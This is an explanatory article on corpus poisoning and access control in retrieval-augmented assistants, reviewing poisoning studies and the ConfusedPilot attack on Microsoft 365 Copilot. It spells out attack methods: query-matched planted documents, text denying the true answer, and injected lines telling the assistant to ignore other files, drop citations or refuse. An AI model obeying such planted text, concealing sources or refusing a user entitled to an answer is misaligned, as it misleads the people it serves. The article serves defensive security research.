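# Weak access control in retrieval and the targeted contamination of grounded answers

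## How a grounded answer is assembled and where permissions enter

In an AI assistant built with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question from passages that a search step has fetched and placed in its prompt. Researchers introduced the term in 2020. The technique gives the model access to material its training data lacks, such as a company's internal files or last week's news, and lets the assistant show where an answer came from. The corpus is the collection of documents the search step can draw on. A grounded answer is one that rests on the fetched passages, usually with citations to them.

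A grounded answer is only as good as the corpus it draws on. If the wrong person can add a document to that corpus, their text can appear in someone else's answer with a citation. Security researchers use the term corpus poisoning for changing a system's answers by planting documents in its corpus. The attacker needs no access to the model's weights, its system prompt or the servers it runs on. *DenialRAG* (2026), a paper on one such attack, lists Wikipedia edits and indexed web pages among the public routes into a corpus, and company wikis, shared documentation and imported third-party material among the private ones. According to the same paper, standard RAG deployments generally treat whatever the search step retrieves as trustworthy. Much then depends on permissions, meaning who may add a document to the corpus, read it or pass it on.

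### From document to answer

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into chunks, the passages that the system will index and retrieve. Small chunks isolate a fact but can lose the context that explains it, and making them larger to keep that context uses up more of the prompt. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. A vector database stores these vectors and serves as the index.

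When a question arrives, the embedding model converts it into a vector too. The retriever scores each chunk in the index by its similarity to this vector and keeps the k highest-scoring chunks, called the top-k. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, write this step as R(q, D) → D_q, where q is the question, D the knowledge base and D_q the k documents retrieved. The system joins the question and documents into one prompt, and the model G produces the answer y = G(q, D_q), with citations if the designers asked for them.

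The score measures how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether the passage is true or who wrote it. Since k is small, a planted chunk that gets into the top-k pushes out a genuine one. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) isolates this effect. Its example is a web page that repeats the terms of a scientific question and then appends misleading text. The attacker controls neither the question nor the retriever, yet influences which evidence the model receives. The citation under the resulting answer can still accurately point to the page the text came from. Such an answer is misgrounded, meaning that it follows its retrieved passages, or appears to, and is wrong because of what the system retrieved or how it attributed that material.

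Planted text can also be used for indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in retrieved content as if its user had given them. This is possible because the model receives the question and the chunks as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which words carry the user's authority. A planted file about a supplier might contain a false price (plain poisoning), an instruction to disregard every other document (injection), or both. The difference matters for defence because a filter that looks for commands will miss a file that only states a wrong number.

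### Access control lists

An access control list (ACL) is the list attached to a document that says who may read, change or share it. Suppose Alice writes a report on the Lisbon office, and its list looks like this:

- Alice: read, write, share
- Bob: read
- Carol: read, write

Bob can open the report but cannot edit it. Carol can edit it but cannot give a colleague, Dan, access. Alice can give Dan access because she has the right to share, which lets her change the access list.

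In Multics, the 1960s operating system that first gave files access control lists, anyone who could modify a folder could change the lists of the files in it. Kenneth Biba explained the consequence in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Such a person could give themselves, or anybody else, access to everything beneath the folder. A file's owner therefore had to trust people who were not on the file's own list.

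Large organisations usually assign people to roles such as "HR" or "Finance" and grant document access to roles rather than to individuals. A user may read any document that at least one of their roles may read. In *HoneyBee*, a system for access-controlled vector search, Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025) write the set of documents that a user u may read as acc(u). Retrieval works on chunks, but they attach permissions to whole documents, so all the vectors from one document share the same permissions.

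### Three points where permissions matter

Admission is the decision to let a document into the searchable index. Often nobody makes this decision consciously. When an assistant automatically indexes a shared drive, anyone who can save a file to the drive can admit it to the index.

The system must also determine which indexed chunks it may serve to the person asking. It usually does this through permission trimming, which removes from the search results every chunk that the person may not read.

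Trimming works only if the search runs under the right identity. An assistant may query the index through an application account that can read everything, or it may pass along the user's identity. According to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search*, the documentation of a commercial search service, a protected document appears only if the calling application has a suitable role and the request also carries the user's own token. In two preview versions from 2025, the service returned all documents if an application authenticated itself properly but sent no user token. An application that did not check for the token could have shown them to anyone, even if the access lists on the documents were correct. Since November 2025, a request without a token returns only public documents.

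### The same question, different evidence

These pieces give a definition on which the rest depends. Let C(u) be the candidate set of user u, that is, all chunks that u may read. The evidence behind u's answer to a question q is then

TopK(q, C(u)),

the k highest-scoring chunks within that set. The retriever of Arzanipour and colleagues, R(q, D), has no place for a user: everyone who asks q gets the same D_q. Zhong and colleagues do include the user, and define the goal of the search as the most relevant documents subject to that user's permissions. Once the user enters the formula, two people who type the same question can get answers built on different evidence.

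In a hypothetical attack, Bob and Carol both ask for the approved budget of the Lisbon office, and k is 2. The attacker is Eve, a colleague with no rights over Alice's report. She has written a file with an inflated figure, worded it to match the question, and shared it only with Bob.

| Chunk | Score | Which of Bob and Carol may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Eve's planted file | 0.88 | Bob |
| Alice's report | 0.82 | both |
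| Budget note | 0.78 | both |

The assistant retrieves Eve's file and Alice's report for Bob, but Alice's report and the budget note for Carol. Bob's results no longer include the note, which would have confirmed Alice's figure, so the model must answer him from one genuine source and one false source that matches the question better. If Carol tests the assistant because Bob's answer looked odd, it retrieves two genuine documents that agree, so she will find nothing wrong however many times she repeats the test.

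An administrator's view of the results can also mislead. Microsoft acknowledges that queries with permission data are hard to debug because the results differ from user to user, and it offers a mode that returns documents regardless of permissions. In the example, that mode would rank Eve's file first. But if the index also held two board papers that Bob may not read, scoring 0.90 and 0.91, they would push Eve's file out of the administrator's top two. An investigator therefore has to run Bob's question with Bob's permissions to see what misled him.

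Ties aside, a planted chunk reaches u's evidence exactly when u may read it and fewer than k other chunks in C(u) score higher. Eve's file would still have got in at 0.79, and would have failed at 0.77. Narrow permissions keep a planted file away from people who cannot open it, but for those who can, they also reduce the number of genuine documents that might have outranked it. Suppose Dan has just joined, and can read Alice's report but not the budget note or anything else in the index. If Eve shares her file with Dan, it reaches his top two at almost any score, because nothing else competes for second place (unless the system also requires a minimum score).

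### Who may read, and whose text may influence what

No permission check failed in Bob's case. Eve was entitled to write and share her file, and Bob was entitled to read it. The problem was one of integrity, meaning whose text may influence what. Read permissions protect confidentiality, which computer security has treated as a separate problem for about fifty years.

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) introduced the standard formal model of confidentiality. In the version restated in a later MITRE report, every user's program and every file has a security level. A program may read a file only if the file's level is no higher than its own, and may write to a file only if the file's level is no lower. Together, these rules keep information from moving to a lower level. The reading rule keeps a clerk out of secret files, and the writing rule stops a program with secret clearance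 from copying what it has read into a file the clerk can open.

The confidentiality model allows text to move from lower to higher security levels. A clerk may write into a secret file because that leaks nothing. If a corpus enforced the same rules perfectly, an outsider's text could still reach the evidence retrieved for the most privileged user.

Biba's strict integrity policy reverses both rules. A program s may read a file o only if i(s) ≤ i(o), and may write to o only if i(o) ≤ i(s), where i is the integrity level (Young, *Modeling Integrity*, lecture slides, University of Texas). According to Purdue University's slides, *Integrity Models*, the ban on writing up stops direct malicious modification, and the ban on reading down stops "indirect sabotage by contaminated data". Biba illustrated the two threats with a knife attack and poison slipped into the victim's food. Corpus poisoning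 is like the second, because Eve never touches Alice's report, Bob's account or the model.

The guarantee follows in one line. Suppose text travels along a chain in which program s₁ reads file o₁ and writes o₂, program s₂ reads o₂ and writes o₃, and so on. At every link the two rules together give

i(oⱼ₊₁) ≤ i(sⱼ) ≤ i(oⱼ),

so the last file in the chain can never have a higher integrity level than the first. Untrusted text cannot end up in a trusted document, however many hands it passes through. This holds only if somebody assigned the levels correctly in the first place, as the report concedes.

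ACLs offer no such guarantee. MITRE's report describes a case in which user A can write a file that user B can read, and B can also write a second file that A cannot change. A's text can reach the second file through B, even though every individual access is legitimate. In the same way, if Bob pastes his assistant's answer into the quarterly plan, Eve's figure ends up in a document that she could never have edited.

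An individual document's secrecy and trustworthiness can also differ, so one label cannot express both. The report mentions a database of transport routes that many programs should be able to read but almost nobody should be able to change. An anonymous tip in a fraud investigation, by contrast, is highly confidential but barely reliable.

Under strict integrity, however, an assistant working at a high integrity level could not read incoming email at all, which is the main reason many users want one. Biba considered two looser policies. Under a "low-water mark" policy, a program may read anything, but its own level drops to that of the least trusted file it has read. A RAG answer would then be only as trustworthy as its least trusted chunk. Biba found this behaviour "rather disagreeable" because a program's level could only fall, leaving fewer files that it could change. His "ring" policy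 fixes the levels, forbids writing to higher levels and allows all reading, so each program is responsible for validating what it reads. Ordinary RAG resembles the ring policy, except that the validating is left to a language model.

The literature on RAG permissions focuses mainly on confidentiality. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) groups access control with privacy, in a category it describes as governing who can access retrieved knowledge and what they can infer from it. *enclawed* (2026), a framework for hardening the gateways of personal AI assistants, adopts Bell and LaPadula's model as its main axis and lists Biba's as "complementary, future work". The paper gives the reason that its intended users handle data such as health records and market-sensitive information, and care most about leaks. That priority is sensible for a hospital, but it does not address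 Eve's file. Another survey, *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), points out that zero unauthorized retrieval "says nothing about what happens when the user *is* authorized". The survey is discussing copyright, but the point also applies to Bob, who was an authorized user. These papers do not provide a count of deployed systems, but they are fair evidence that most RAG permission schemes enforce confidentiality and leave integrity to other mechanisms.

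One exception, *PerMIT* (2026), applies Biba's idea to the stored memory of AI agents. Content from an untrusted source must not drive a sensitive action unless the user has explicitly approved the exact value involved. For example, a payment to an account number found in an email would need the user to confirm that number. The formal argument depends on what the user types being independent of what the screen shows, although, according to the paper itself, displayed content can influence what the user types. This is a large gap for grounded answers, because Bob can read Eve's figure, believe it and type it himself.

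### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an older failure that helps to classify these cases. At Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, a compiler had permission to write files in its system folder so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same folder. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that folder, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

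The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did. It held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which it was using for each write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler one for the billing file, and he had none. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined freedom from such attacks in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* and related it to information-flow integrity, the family of properties to which Biba's rules belong.

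A RAG assistant can become a confused deputy in at least two ways. If it searches with an application account that can read everything, Bob can use it to obtain documents he could not open himself. Passing along Bob's identity fixes this, much as the extra system call did at Tymshare. But even when the search runs correctly as Bob, a retrieved chunk may contain instructions from Eve, and the assistant may use Bob's authority to carry them out. The attack can then reach whatever Bob can access. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise notes that an attacker with few privileges can use indirect prompt injection to plant instructions in a low-classification document, and that checking the user's identity before retrieval does not stop the model from acting on them.

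The confused deputy analogy is weaker when a file merely contains a false number. ConfusedPilot, an attack in which an employee's false file misleads a colleague's assistant, takes its name from Hardy's confused deputy. In the simplest version of such an attack, however, the assistant only reads files the colleague may read and reports what it finds, so it uses no authority the colleague would object to. Hardy's remedy does little here because the system lacks a rule about whose documents may count as evidence.

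## Laboratory poisoning: how few planted documents are enough

Eve's file had to do two things to mislead Bob. It had to score high enough for the retriever to pick it, and then it had to win over the model, which also had Alice's genuine report in the prompt. Every corpus-poisoning attack faces the same two conditions, and researchers measure them with separate rates. Target exposure is the share of targeted questions for which at least one planted document reaches the top-k. The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions that the system answers as the attacker wanted. If the system would never have given the attacker's answer on its own, then

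attack success rate = target exposure × s,

where s is the share of exposed questions on which the planted text prevails.

The two conditions favour different kinds of text. Repeating a question word for word is an easy way to rank highly for it but doesn't make a wrong answer persuasive, and a persuasive case for that answer may share few words with the question. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, compared five attacks that each planted one document per question. On Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia, all five attacks got planted text into the top five results every time. One attack ranked first for 90% of the questions but fooled the model Llama-3-8B on only 32%. Another ranked first for 47% and fooled it on 88%.

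### PoisonedRAG and what became of its numbers

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, split the planted text into two parts, one to meet each condition. The first part gets the text retrieved. If the attacker cannot see inside the retriever, this part is simply the question. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can tune the wording further with an optimisation procedure. The second part states the wrong answer in fluent prose. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, call PoisonedRAG the first systematic demonstration of this kind of poisoning against language models.

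The attacker plants five such texts for each target question. The preprint *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports a 97% success rate with this method on Natural Questions, in a database of 2,681,468 clean texts. For each question, that is about two planted texts per million clean ones. Five rival methods had success rates below 70%. The size of the database offers little protection because the planted texts compete only with other texts that resemble the question, and a collection of millions may contain only a handful of those.

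Later studies measured lower success rates. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran thirteen attacks under common conditions, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers from the top five texts. The black-box attack of Zou and colleagues succeeded on 62% of the questions from Natural Questions. Zhang's team attributed the gap mainly to the change of language model, since PaLM 2, which the original experiment used, is no longer available. Munir and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo with the top fifty passages and measured 67% on the same dataset, 87% on HotpotQA (questions that need two articles to answer) and 64% on MS-MARCO (web search queries). So "above 90%" describes the original set-up. For the later models, 60% to 90% is a fairer summary, which is still a high success rate.

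In the original Natural Questions database, most questions retrieve only one text with the correct answer, which leaves the other places in the top five open to planted texts. Zhang and colleagues built two expanded versions with more correct texts, worded close to the target questions. The success rate of the five-text attack fell from 62% to 11% in the medium expansion and 3% in the large one. Both conditions became harder to meet: genuine texts outranked many of the planted ones, and the model received the right answer several times. The attack that held up best was a variant of CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which presents the correct answer as out of date. Its success rate fell from 88% to 50% and then 20%.

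The paper interprets this as a simple form of protection, and it may be one for an encyclopedia. But the extra texts were written for this purpose. A company may have only one document with the approved budget of its Lisbon office, and nobody will write ten more to protect it.

### What it takes to be retrieved

These experiments measure the final answer, so they give little evidence of how the planted text got into the prompt. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* covers only that first step, using 623 questions from two public collections. SciFact has 300 of the questions, about scientific claims, and 5,183 documents. NFCorpus has the other 323, about health and nutrition, and 3,633 documents. For each question, the researchers added five planted documents, tested that question alone, and then removed them. Five documents are 0.10% of SciFact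 and 0.14% of NFCorpus.

The main retriever was a hybrid that merged a ranking by shared keywords with one by latent semantic analysis, an older statistical method for comparing texts by topic. The researchers scored its results with nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which rewards a ranking for putting relevant documents near the top. A document at position i earns its relevance divided by log₂(i + 1). The score is the total for the top ten documents divided by the best possible total. If a question has only one relevant document, the score is 1 when that document is first, 0.63 when it is second and 0.36 when it is sixth.

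| Planted documents per question | SciFact: nDCG | SciFact: target exposure | SciFact: genuine evidence in top ten | NFCorpus: nDCG | NFCorpus: target exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.465 | 0% | 66.3% | 0.267 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.328 | 100% | 64.7% | 0.230 | 88.9% |
| 3 | 0.232 | 100% | 59.3% | 0.186 | 90.7% |
| 5 | 0.183 | 100% | 54.7% | 0.160 | 91.0% |

One planted document was enough to reach the top ten for every SciFact question. The other four mostly pushed the genuine documents further down. The fall from 0.465 to 0.183, about 61%, is close to what displacement alone would cause, because five planted documents at the top move a relevant document from first place to sixth, which reduces its score by 64%.

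The nDCG figures make the damage look more complete than it was. The hybrid retriever found genuine evidence for only 66.3% of SciFact questions even without an attack, and it still found some for 54.7% with five planted documents. A model given all ten results would often receive genuine evidence alongside the planted text, but a model given only the top five might receive only planted text. The experiments on answers commonly use five or fewer results.

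The planted documents in this test contained the full question, followed by text from a set of prompt injections. The injection text made almost no difference to retrieval on SciFact. With a small modern embedding model, BGE-small, documents that contained only the question reached 100% exposure on both collections. Planted documents rank highly because they resemble the question, so a document without suspicious commands ranks just as well.

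Real attackers rarely know the exact question, so the researchers also tested attacks based on only part of it. For the 162 SciFact questions with at least eight distinctive terms, they gave the attacker a few of those terms at random. With two terms, about a fifth of the question's vocabulary, at least one of the five planted documents reached the top ten for 39.5% of the questions. With four terms, about two-fifths, this rose to 89.5%. On NFCorpus, two random terms gave 84.8%, but this is weaker evidence that partial knowledge is enough, because the typical question there has only two distinctive terms.

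Eve can easily meet this requirement. She doesn't need to know how Bob will phrase his question about the Lisbon budget, because most versions will include "Lisbon", "budget", "approved" and the year.

The experiment also shows why the planted share of a corpus is a poor measure of risk. When the researchers planted five documents for every SciFact question at once, the planted share rose from 0.10% to 22.45%, but the hybrid's nDCG fell only from 0.183 to 0.138. Five documents aimed at one question had already done most of the harm to that question. (Filters that rejected documents for overlapping too much with the question kept many planted ones out, at a price in genuine ones.)

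The study generated no answers, so it does not show that a model would have based its answers on the planted documents. The collections are also small, and the relevance labels used to compute the scores are incomplete.

### One document per question

Even if one planted document is enough to ensure retrieval, it may not be enough to change the model's answer. Planting one is more realistic than planting five, because an insider may be able to edit one wiki page without anyone noticing, and five near-copies are easier to spot. CorruptRAG was an early attack limited to one document. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues proposed another, AuthChain, which backs the wrong answer with invented expert support.

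*DenialRAG* tests an idea that earlier one-document attacks typically avoided. They left the correct answer out of the planted text or, like CorruptRAG, presented it as out of date rather than as wrong all along. The concern was that mentioning it might remind the model of what it already knew. The new attack names the correct answer and explains it away as a common mistake. The planted passage has at most 100 words. The researchers tried it on 100 questions from each of three datasets, all of which the system answered correctly before the attack, and gave each model the top five passages. These are the success rates on Natural Questions, in per cent:

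| Model | Plain assertion | Direct injection | Denial of the true answer | "Out of date" (CorruptRAG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68 | 50 | 89 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 84 | 88 | 66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 86 | 84 | 79 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 84 | 79 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 41 | 55 | 44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 92 | 69 | 82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 54 | 44 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49 | 34 | 60 | 60 |

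The plain assertion is the attack of Zou and colleagues reduced to one text. Denial outperforms it on every model except GPT-5.5. Removing only the denial from the passage lowered the average success rate across four models from 79.0% to 58.5%. Removing only the key terms borrowed from the question lowered it to 69.5%. Both parts matter, but most of this attack's advantage comes from the denial.

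Stronger models resist these attacks better on average. Across the three datasets, the denial attack succeeded on 83.5% of questions with the four cheaper models and 53.2% with the four frontier models. CorruptRAG's success rate fell much less, from 76.5% to 64.7%, and it reached 91% with GPT-5.5 on HotpotQA. *DenialRAG* offers a plausible reason. A model can use what it learned in training to check a claim that the usual answer was always wrong, but it can't rule out that a fact has changed since. The benchmark questions concern public facts that a model may well have learned in training. If this explanation is right, better models will not solve the problem for company data such as the Lisbon budget, which no model has learned and which can change.

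The researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. Stronger models probably give such responses more often, so the attack success rates reported for frontier models may be somewhat too high.

Lu and colleagues built their attack on the same "out of date" idea. The planted document states that the old answer used to be right, describes invented events that changed it, and attributes the new answer to several supposed authorities. Across four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions, and it matched or beat all four rival attacks in each of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

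The corpora in that experiment were tiny, however. For Natural Questions, the researchers indexed only 115 to 127 of the 2.7 million clean passages and added 100 planted documents, so nearly half of the index was planted. For MS-MARCO, they indexed 9,139 clean passages, and the success rate was only 61% to 63%. Another test with up to 100,000 HotpotQA documents suggests that the attack does not depend on a small corpus, but each result comes from a single run. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. They also warn that different attacks may have been tested on different samples of questions, which makes a lead of a few percentage points meaningless.

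Success rates from one paper generally do not hold in another. *DenialRAG* measured a 56% success rate for the one-text version of PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B, while Lu and colleagues measured 30% with the same model and dataset. The two studies used different retrievers, corpora and rules for counting a success. The papers do agree that a single well-written document is often enough.

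A single document may also be harder to defend against than five. TrustRAG is a defence that groups the retrieved passages and discards suspicious ones. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, where planted texts filled nearly all of the top five results, TrustRAG cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 62% to 5%. *DenialRAG* reports a drop only from 49% to 43% with one planted text and the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Part of the difference is probably due to five near-copies forming a conspicuous group, unlike a single document, though the implementations may also differ.

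RobustRAG, which has the model answer from separate groups of passages and then combines the answers by vote, did much better against single planted documents. It cut the success rate of the denial attack on GPT-4o-mini from 84% to 12%. But voting can also reject the correct answer when only one passage contains it. In one configuration tested by Munir and colleagues, a simplified version of RobustRAG stopped nearly all attacks on HotpotQA, but the system answered only 5% of the questions correctly. They do not regard that configuration as typical.

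### Surviving the chunker

The benchmark passages are short, so the planted text enters the index in one piece. An ordinary office document is split into several chunks, and a split can separate the part of the planted text that resembles the question from the part that contains the false answer. The attack needs both parts in the same chunk, because the chunk with the false answer is not retrieved on its own.

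Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confundo* that earlier papers overstated the danger for this reason. They placed the planted text inside longer documents and tuned the target system as a practitioner would, settling on chunks of 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) and retrieving the top three. On questions about the Harry Potter books, answered by Llama-3-8B, AuthChain was the strongest of the four older attacks, with a 54% success rate. Rewording the questions reduced the older attacks' success by another 40 to 50%. Zhang and colleagues found that poisoning was also less effective in conversations, where the assistant rewrites each question in light of what came before.

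To build an attack for these conditions, the team then trained a small language model to write planted texts. They rewarded it when a text ranked well, misled a stand-in model, read naturally, and kept working after a random cut to the text or a rewording of the question. The attacker needs no access to the target system. The attack, also called Confundo, succeeded on 88% of the Harry Potter questions, and rewording the questions reduced its success by only 7%. When other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the answers, the rate stayed between 86% and 92%. Without the training for cuts and rewordings, the rate on Llama-3-8B dropped from 88% to 59%.

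Confundo's lead may be partly due to its shorter texts, which average 31 words, against 115 for AuthChain. At the paper's ratio of words to tokens, a 115-word text is too long for a 128-token chunk, so the chunker always splits it. A text of 40 tokens, about the length of Confundo's, straddles a boundary only about 30% of the time when placed at random in a long document. The older attacks improved with larger chunks, while Confundo got slightly weaker because its short text then shared a chunk with more genuine material.

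Chunking hinders careless attackers only by accident. It gives no protection against an attacker who keeps the false statement short and words it so that either half is enough on its own. An employee who writes one false sentence into a report has kept it short without trying.

### What the experiments take for granted

Published threat models, which state what the attacker knows and can do, differ much more in what the attacker knows than in what the attacker is allowed to write.

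| Work | What the attacker may add | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Munir and colleagues, following Zou and colleagues | Several documents per question | The question; in the white-box version, also the retriever's parameters |
| Zhang and colleagues | Arbitrary text, through the sources that feed the database | Varies by attack |
| *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* | One, three or five documents per question | Anything from none of the question's terms to all of them |
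| *DenialRAG* | One document of up to 100 words | The question and the correct answer |
| Lu and colleagues | One document per question | The question |
| Hu and colleagues | Text in documents that the system will ingest | The question, though not its exact wording |

These studies all let the attacker add text to the corpus, without testing how the attacker would get that access or whether a reviewer would stop the document. Lu and colleagues state that their evaluation does not cover whether a real deployment would grant such access. *DenialRAG* assumes that the defender does not control everything that enters the corpus, an assumption that is realistic for a company wiki.

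For some corpora, the attacker already has the write access that the attack assumes. Hu and colleagues demonstrate a defensive use of their method in which a website's owner, who needs nobody's permission to edit the site, adds text invisible to human visitors to spoil the answers of anyone who scrapes its pages. On a test page about a fictitious academic, a RAG system could answer 40 questions before the change and 2 after it.

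The other shared assumption is that everyone reads the same corpus. In every formula and experiment here the retriever searches one collection, with no variable for the person asking. *DenialRAG* mentions enterprise wikis and insiders, but its index has no access lists either. With permissions included, the chance that an attack succeeds against user u is

P(admitted) × P(in u's top-k | admitted) × P(prevails | in u's top-k).

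Laboratory experiments set the first factor to 1 and calculate the second as if u could read everything. The success rates above are therefore the chance that a reader is misled once the planted document is in the index and the reader has access to it. The experiments don't measure how often attackers get that far.

Access lists reduce the second factor to zero for people who cannot open the planted file. For people who can, the lists also hide genuine documents that would compete with it, as they did for Dan. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with expanded corpora suggest how much this could help an attacker. The same attack succeeded on 62% of questions when it typically competed with one correct text, and on 3% when it competed with many. None of these experiments varied permissions, so the size of the effect is unknown, but for an employee who can open only one genuine document about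 the Lisbon budget, the attack's success rate is probably closer to 62% than to 3%.

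## An employee's false report in a shared drive

The laboratory experiments had no access lists, so they could not show how well planted text works in a product that enforces permissions. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack of the same name on such a product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers from a company's files, emails and meeting transcripts. The tests used documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing company files. The researchers worked at the University of Texas at Austin, and one of them also ran Symmetry Systems, which sells data-security tools. Their attacker is an employee who uses only the permissions she already has.

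### One false report, with and without an instruction

The fictional company in the paper sells fleece jackets in a region called Whoville. Alice, the regional sales manager, writes a memo reporting that last quarter's sales rose by 25% to 65% in the three districts and announcing an expansion into a fourth. Bob, the executive sales director, relies on Copilot to find and summarise such memos. Eve, a saleswoman who works under Alice, wants to damage the company's business in Whoville. She writes a near-copy of the memo in which sales fell by the same percentages and the company is closing its operations in the region, and shares it with Alice and Bob.

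Eve's first attempt failed. When Bob asked about jacket sales, Copilot gave him both accounts, named an author for each and linked to both files. He would probably have asked why the accounts disagreed, and Eve would have had to explain hers. *DenialRAG* would have counted this answer as a success, so some of the successes in the laboratory studies may also be answers that would have made a reader suspicious.

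Eve then added a line stating that her document "trumps all other documents" and that nothing else should be cited. Copilot then gave Bob only her version and linked only to her file. The line worked whether she put it at the beginning, middle or end of the report.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues could not see inside Copilot, but they inferred from its answers that Alice's memo still reached the prompt and that the model followed Eve's instruction to ignore it. If so, the added line did not affect retrieval, so target exposure was the same in both attempts and only the chance that the planted text would prevail changed.

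The paper also lists other wordings. One is that the file contains the correct data and should be the only source. Another is that the file has the most recent information and everything else is outdated, which is close to CorruptRAG's method. This wording would be hard to filter out because many genuine reports include a statement that they replace an earlier one.

Eve could paste any of these lines unchanged into a budget or a safety report, whereas PoisonedRAG writes a new text for each target question. The file must still resemble the question closely enough for Copilot to retrieve it.

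In the printed answers that report Eve's version, Copilot gives her falling percentages but Alice's dollar amounts. For example, it gives $11.1 million for North Whoville, while Eve's file has $1.1 million. In the failed attempt, the two links are swapped. Copilot may have mixed up the memos, or the researchers may have made mistakes transcribing the dialogues. The paper does not mention these discrepancies, so it is safer to treat the dialogues as illustrations than as exact records.

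### Hiding the source or blocking the answer

With only the first instruction, Bob could still click the link and see that the file belonged to Eve. With a second instruction not to cite the document "for privacy reasons", Copilot gave him the false account without a link. RoyChowdhury and colleagues worry that a reader might take such an answer for Copilot's own knowledge and trust it more. A cautious reader would reject any answer without a source, so the assistant would be useless to them for that question.

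The missing link also makes the false answer harder to investigate. Someone who repeats Bob's question with Bob's permissions will reproduce the answer, but will not be able to tell from it which file it came from.

A third line labelled the report as confidential and not to be shared. Copilot then refused to answer Bob's question, citing a security policy. It withheld Alice's memo too, though Bob had permission to read it. The paper suggests either that the words set off a content filter or that the model treated everything in its prompt as confidential. Either way, a junior employee could use a safeguard against leaks to stop a director from getting answers on a chosen topic. This does less damage than a false answer, because Bob notices the refusal immediately and can look for the memo himself.

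### The permissions Eve needed

Eve needed permission to create a file where Copilot would index it and to share that file with Bob, which most office workers have. She did not need to edit Alice's memo, open Bob's other files, use his account or type anything into his Copilot. Permission trimming would not have removed her report from Bob's results, because he was allowed to read it.

In the scenario, Eve can also read Alice's memo, which makes it easy to imitate. She could probably succeed with less access, since the attack worked in one of the timing tests below when the attacker could read only half of the genuine documents on the topic. The researchers did not test an attacker who could read none of them.

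How Eve shares the file can also matter. In its documentation on Copilot's semantic index, Microsoft describes an organisation-wide index of SharePoint files that shows each user only the results that user may read. A file enters this index if Eve saves it to a site that Bob can already open. If she instead sends him a link that works for the whole company, the file enters only the personal indexes of people who click the link. Under these rules, Eve does best with write access to a site that Bob reads, because he then doesn't have to click a link.

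### How quickly the answers changed

To measure the delay, the researchers filled a SharePoint drive with documents generated from HotpotQA, the question set used in several of the laboratory studies. They added planted files, put the same question to Copilot again and again, and recorded when the answer changed. These are the delays for the instruction to ignore other documents:

| Genuine documents on the topic | Delay with 1% as many planted files | Delay with 10% as many planted files |
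|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74 seconds (1 file) | 84 seconds (10 files) |
| 200 | 123 seconds (2 files) | 203 seconds (20 files) |
| 300 | 202 seconds (3 files) | 267 seconds (30 files) |
| 400 | 291 seconds (4 files) | 305 seconds (40 files) |
| 500 | 336 seconds (5 files) | 406 seconds (50 files) |

In the 1% column, each additional hundred genuine documents lengthened the delay by about 65 seconds on average. Adding more planted files also lengthened it. RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute both effects to the extra work of indexing and retrieving more files. This seems more plausible than genuine documents hindering the attack, as they did in the expanded corpora of Zhang and colleagues. If genuine and planted files had been competing for places in the top-k, adding planted files should have shortened the delay.

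The other two instructions took longer to work. With 100 genuine documents and one planted, Copilot stopped citing the file after 213 seconds and stopped answering after 284. When the first attack was already in place, these delays fell to 38 and 57 seconds. Copilot may already have indexed Eve's file by then and only had to register a change to it, though the paper does not confirm this.

The test of narrower access again used 500 genuine documents and five planted ones. The answer changed after 336 seconds when the attacker could read all 500 genuine documents, and after 587 seconds when she could read only 250. With 50 planted documents, the time rose from 406 to 615 seconds. Narrower access slowed the attack by about four minutes but did not stop it.

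The paper does not explain why changing Eve's reading rights had any effect. Bob's evidence should depend on what Bob may read, C(Bob), not on what Eve may read. Copilot's ranking may depend partly on who works with whom, since Microsoft describes using signals from a user's "close network" to rank content. Or changing the permissions on 250 files may have given the indexer more work. Both explanations are guesses. The test also did not change Bob's reading rights or Eve's writing rights, which determine whether her file can reach him.

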